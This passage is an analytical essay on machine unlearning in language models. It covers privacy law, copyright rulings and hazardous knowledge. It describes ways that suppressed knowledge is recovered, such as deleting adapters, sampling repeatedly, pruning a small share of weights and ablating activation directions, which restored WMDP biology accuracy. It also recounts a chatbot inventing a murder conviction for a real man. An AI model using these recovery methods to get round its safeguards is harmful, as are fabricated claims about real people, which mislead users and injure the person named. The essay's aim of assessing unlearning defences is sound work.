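Ryle's account can handle that case, since the man lost the ability for a time and then acquired it again. It has more trouble with a model that fails every prompt, then names dogs after training on ten labelled photographs. Whether the model had lost the ability depends on which circumstances we count, and its answers after training look the same whether the knowledge came from the old weights or the new photographs. To tell remembering from learning again, we have to ask what produced the answers. A control model trained on the same ten photographs provides evidence about this, even if nobody can locate the trace.

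The comparison with people is also limited because there are more ways to retrieve information from a model than from a brain. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the model, reset it after each question, and adjust the weights until the answer appears. Nobody can do this to a person's brain, and a person meets only a limited number of cues in a lifetime. Inaccessibility is therefore fairly stable in a person, but information in a model can be inaccessible to a customer and still accessible to an engineer who has the weights.

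The reason forgetting is valuable may also differ. In *The Epistemology of Forgetting* (2011), Kourken Michaelian argues that normal human forgetting is close to a virtue, a mean between retaining too much and too little, because a finite memory works better without clutter. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether an old telephone number is gone or merely never comes to mind, but the difference matters a great deal if the aim is to keep the number from someone determined to find it.

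## What privacy, copyright and safety each require

On the pragmatic view, the right definition of forgetting depends on its purpose and on who might try to recover the information. A woman who wants a model to forget her phone number may need something different from a government that wants it to forget how to make a nerve agent. Ren and colleagues defend a version of this view. They think complete removal is worth pursuing as research, but argue that suppression may be enough in a commercial product if the model no longer reproduces the target under expected conditions of use. In such cases, they would let developers prefer suppression, because nobody can yet guarantee removal from a language model.

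People who want the information need not keep to the expected conditions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, therefore ranks its three levels of forgetting by the access an attacker has. Suppression holds only against people who can do nothing but ask questions, and who don't search hard for a way round it. Weakened representations raise the cost for someone who also knows the model's architecture or how the developers unlearned the material. Only true forgetting protects against someone who has the weights. The survey then gives a minimum level for each kind of material:

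| Material | Attacker's assumed access | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted text | Questions only | Suppression |
| Personal data | Questions, plus knowledge of the model or method | Weakened representations |
| False statements the model invents | Ordinary use | Weakened representations |
| Hazardous knowledge | Anything from questions to the weights | True forgetting |
| Responses to a planted trigger | The weights, or knowledge of the trigger | True forgetting |

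Ren and colleagues nearly reverse the order of privacy and safety, suggesting that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. The two rankings fit different situations, since suppression is a plausible safeguard for a company's own chatbot but a poor one for a model that anyone can download.

The survey's middle level is less clear than the other two. It includes relearning as an attack available to someone who knows only the architecture or the unlearning method, but relearning means training the model further, which requires the weights or at least a service that lets customers fine-tune the model.

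### The same model, offered online and then released

Suppose a company trains a small add-on module to make a chatbot withhold a private person's home address, leaving the chatbot's original weights unchanged. At first, the company offers the chatbot only through a website. Customers can reword the question, translate it or ask it again, but the company chooses the sampling settings, filters the answers, limits the number of questions and can fix reported leaks. If 1% of sampled answers reveal the address and get past the filter, a customer who asks ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

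Then the company publishes the weights along with the module. The network is the same as before, but anyone who downloads it can delete the module and recover the original model. Ren and colleagues point out more generally that adapters cannot erase what a frozen base model has learned.

Changing the original weights would close that route but leave others open. Someone with a copy could draw 1,000 answers overnight, about ten of which would contain the address. If the wrong answers named hundreds of different streets, the correct address would stand out because it was repeated. They could also write the start of the answer themselves, steer the activations or train the model further. The company can't watch or limit any of this, and it can't recall the file when somebody invents a better attack.

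In the notation of the dispositional definition, the circumstances a website customer can bring about are a subset of those open to someone with the weights:

$$C_{\text{web}} \subset C_{\text{weights}}.$$

The same network can therefore count as having forgotten the address relative to $C_{\text{web}}$ and as having retained it relative to $C_{\text{weights}}$. The pragmatic definition is awkward as an account of what forgetting is, because a model would stop having forgotten something as soon as its owner released the weights. It is more convincing as an account of what a developer has to show. A developer who claims that a model has forgotten something should then state what access to the model the claim assumes, and a company that relies on suppression also has to keep its weights from being stolen.

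### Removing information and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing information and suppressing it in a model's output are different goals, and that neither guarantees the other. Suppression can leave the information in the parameters, so it will not satisfy a law that requires a company to remove a record from the training data. A model can still produce the output after removal, because it generalises from what remains.

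In one of their examples, a company could delete every record containing a telephone number and retrain its model, and the new model might still generate the number from general patterns in telephone numbers. This is a weak example because a number generated by chance, without any link to its owner, reveals nothing.

Their image example is stronger. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The collection contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs, like the ones people take at Disney World. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model still produced a recognisable image of him.

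The distinction is hard to dispute, but there are replies to the pessimism that goes with it. Ren and colleagues would say that missing one of the two goals doesn't matter to a developer who needs only the other. Bogen and colleagues largely agree, since they accept that suppression may be enough to satisfy some laws and ask judges and policymakers to set reasonable expectations of imperfect methods.

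The goals can also coincide. When O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous biology from the training data, the resulting models answered questions about it badly and were hard to retrain on it. Specialised virology appears in relatively few documents, whereas Mickey Mouse also appears in places such as holiday photographs. Removing data is therefore more likely to prevent outputs when the remaining data doesn't contain the same information.

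Suppression can also be a step towards removal, as when Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network to copy a suppressed model's outputs.

### Personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand erasure of their personal data in several situations, such as when a company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. It has exceptions, including some for research and the public interest. It does not specify what erasure from a neural network would involve.

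Bogen and colleagues point out that the reason for the request matters. If someone objects that a company used her data without consent, hiding the outputs doesn't address her objection. If she is worried about what strangers can find out, deleting her records may not help, because a model can infer things about her from data about similar people.

The best precedent for suppression comes from search engines. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to remove certain links from search results for a person's name on its European versions, but not worldwide. Bogen and colleagues see this as the closest parallel to output suppression, because the information could stay in underlying storage. The parallel is imperfect because the pages behind Google's links belonged to other publishers, who had their own reasons for keeping them online, whereas an AI company controls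 both its model's answers and its weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed model weights in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

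This test combines the internal and behavioural definitions but assumes limited effort to recover the data. A chatbot that only suppresses personal data might pass the query part of the test but fail the extraction part, because its owner has the weights. The Board also expects the required testing to depend on who can access the model, so a public model may need to withstand more testing than one that only a company's employees can reach. Companies have a strong incentive to pass because the GDPR does not apply to the operation of a truly anonymous model.

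Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to the inputs and outputs of the system around it. On that view, a person could demand suppression but not erasure from the weights. The Board's case-by-case test fits the evidence better, because models reproduce some training records word for word and retain nothing recoverable of many others.

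Access also matters to the definition of personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that records with names replaced by codes can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people, without being personal data for a recipient that has no realistic means of doing so.

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb challenged suppression more directly, in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT had replied that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating it after OpenAI added web search. noyb argued that this was not enough, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and a company may not hide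 false information from users while still processing it internally.

The argument is sound if the model associates this man with murder, but it may not. A model can produce a made-up crime when asked about any unfamiliar name, in which case the conviction would have existed only in the answer. Testing the model with invented Norwegian names could help to distinguish these cases. If its answers called those people murderers about as often as they did him, there would be little reason to think that the model held a false record about him. If they called him a murderer far more often, noyb's description would fit.

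Retraining without a forget set would not help either, because probably no document contains the false story. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* makes the same point about invented facts in general and describes unlearning as poorly suited to them. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results. But fine-tuning often suppresses an answer without removing whatever in the model produces it, so this remedy could leave OpenAI still doing what noyb objected to.

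Suppression can also harm the person it is meant to protect. In an earlier complaint, filed in Austria in 2024, noyb reported that OpenAI could block a public figure's incorrect date of birth only by blocking all information about him. A refusal that singles out one private man can also draw attention to him. For privacy, the model should respond to questions about him as it does to questions about people who don't appear in its training data, which is closer to the retraining definition of forgetting than to refusing to answer.

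### Lyrics and photographs

Copyright law raises the question of whether a model's weights are themselves a copy, which privacy law mostly avoids. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won most of its case in November 2025. The Munich Regional Court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), bans OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its language models without permission. A second ban covers reproducing them or making them available in its chatbot's answers. A perfect output filter would satisfy only the second ban.

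The evidence, however, was mostly behavioural. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search and typed simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data. According to the editorial headnotes, the court could infer memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the output of a simple prompt. The lyrics did not have to be identifiable as a separate block of data, because a work broken up into the model's parameters is still physically fixed there. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* also quotes a statement that the probabilities of the memorised words were often close to 100%.

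The simplicity of the prompts also mattered in deciding who was responsible. According to the headnotes, the operator is liable for such outputs, but responsibility can pass to a user who provokes them. There is a technical reason for a similar distinction. Ren and colleagues report that attacks which optimise a model's input vectors directly, instead of using typed words, can make it produce text it was never trained on, so an output obtained that way is poor evidence of a copy.

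The implications of the court's reasoning are less clear for a model that no longer outputs the lyrics. Under the headnotes, memorised lyrics are a copy partly because they can be made perceptible indirectly, so the answer depends on which means of doing this count. Thorough suppression might end the copy if only simple prompts count. If technical tools also count, lyrics that return after brief fine-tuning could still be a copy, at least where a control model doesn't learn them as fast. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists an appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court as pending.

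The English High Court had reached the opposite result a week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. By then Getty had dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images, so suppression had in effect settled that part of the case. Getty had also dropped its claim about training, for lack of evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. The main copyright question left was whether Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained abroad and then offered to British users, was an "infringing copy". Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because its weights had never stored or reproduced the photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

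The two courts disagreed less about neural networks than the results suggest. GEMA showed that a model could reproduce particular lyrics. Getty claimed it was enough that making the model in Britain would have infringed its rights, and did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. Neither judgment shows whether models in general contain copies. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 images for each of 350,000 heavily duplicated training examples, and recovered about a hundred near-copies of training pictures. A model can evidently contain copies of some training pictures but not others.

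GEMA won a second case in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) forbade the company to store five songs and the chorus of a sixth in Germany as parameters or other data structures in a model. Suno had described safeguards against infringement. GEMA replied that these came after the lawsuit and only stopped the model from reproducing songs, but did not address memorisation. This was GEMA's argument, not a finding of the court, but the order does cover storage separately from outputs, as in the OpenAI case.

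GEMA's evidence against Suno lacked a comparison with a generator that had never been trained on the songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's full lyrics, title and style. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", and by GEMA's account chose the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly. Picking the best of many attempts raises the apparent similarity for any generator. GEMA argued that lyrics determine little of a melody beyond which syllables carry the stress. If so, a generator without that training would seldom produce the tune in 176 attempts, and testing one would have strengthened GEMA's case.

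A retrained model would not settle every such dispute. Bogen and colleagues consider a defendant who trains a new model without the plaintiff's work, gets a similar output, and concludes that the work did not cause the original one. They reject this inference because other copies and adaptations of the work may remain in the data. They also doubt the reverse argument, in which a plaintiff claims that a different output shows the work did cause the original, since two models trained on identical data can give different outputs.

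Their discussion of American copyright law shows that unlearning can do little to settle whether a model's outputs infringe. Infringement depends on whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, which no formula can determine. Fair use also permits some copying, including many parodies. A model that could no longer draw anything like Spiderman would therefore fail to fulfil lawful requests as well as unlawful ones.

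Whether suppression is enough for copyrighted text, as the survey claims, therefore depends on the country. The claim is consistent with the English judgment and with most complaints about what a chatbot displays, but not with the Munich orders, under which a company that hosts memorised lyrics in Germany can infringe without showing them to anyone.

### Dangerous knowledge

Safety requires keeping the model from helping people do harm, for example with toxins. Unlike privacy, it does not involve anyone's right to have their data removed. Whether a method is good enough depends on how much help people can still get and how hard it is to get. For ordinary users of an online service, avoidance may be enough, because most will never try to get round a refusal. The provider can monitor those who do, suspend their accounts and improve the filter.

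Once the weights are public, a single skilled person can undo the suppression and pass on the result. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes two ways Łucki and colleagues restored unlearned models' accuracy without teaching them any biology. Removing certain directions from one model's activations raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Across the methods they tested, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights accounted for the whole effect of unlearning, and pruning those weights restored at least 10 percentage points of accuracy.

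The survey concludes that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, and that none of the methods it reviewed reliably achieves it. But it goes too far in describing true forgetting as a defence against every kind of attacker. A model that never read about a subject can still learn it, and even the filtered models built by O'Brien and colleagues could use a relevant passage in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right documents may get substantial help from a model that has forgotten everything in them.

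Bogen and colleagues raise the related problem that people can use harmless answers for harmful purposes, which unlearning cannot control. It is also unclear where dangerous knowledge ends. A model that has lost a recipe for a toxin may reconstruct part of it from ordinary chemistry, and removing that chemistry would make the model useless to students and pharmacists.

Safety requires a different comparison from privacy. A person who wants to be forgotten gains little if the model becomes worse at learning about him than a model that never saw his data, and a conspicuous silence about him may expose him. A model fails the retraining definition if it conspicuously refuses questions about nerve agents, scores below chance on them, or relearns the material more slowly than a reference model retrained without it, but it may be safer than the reference.
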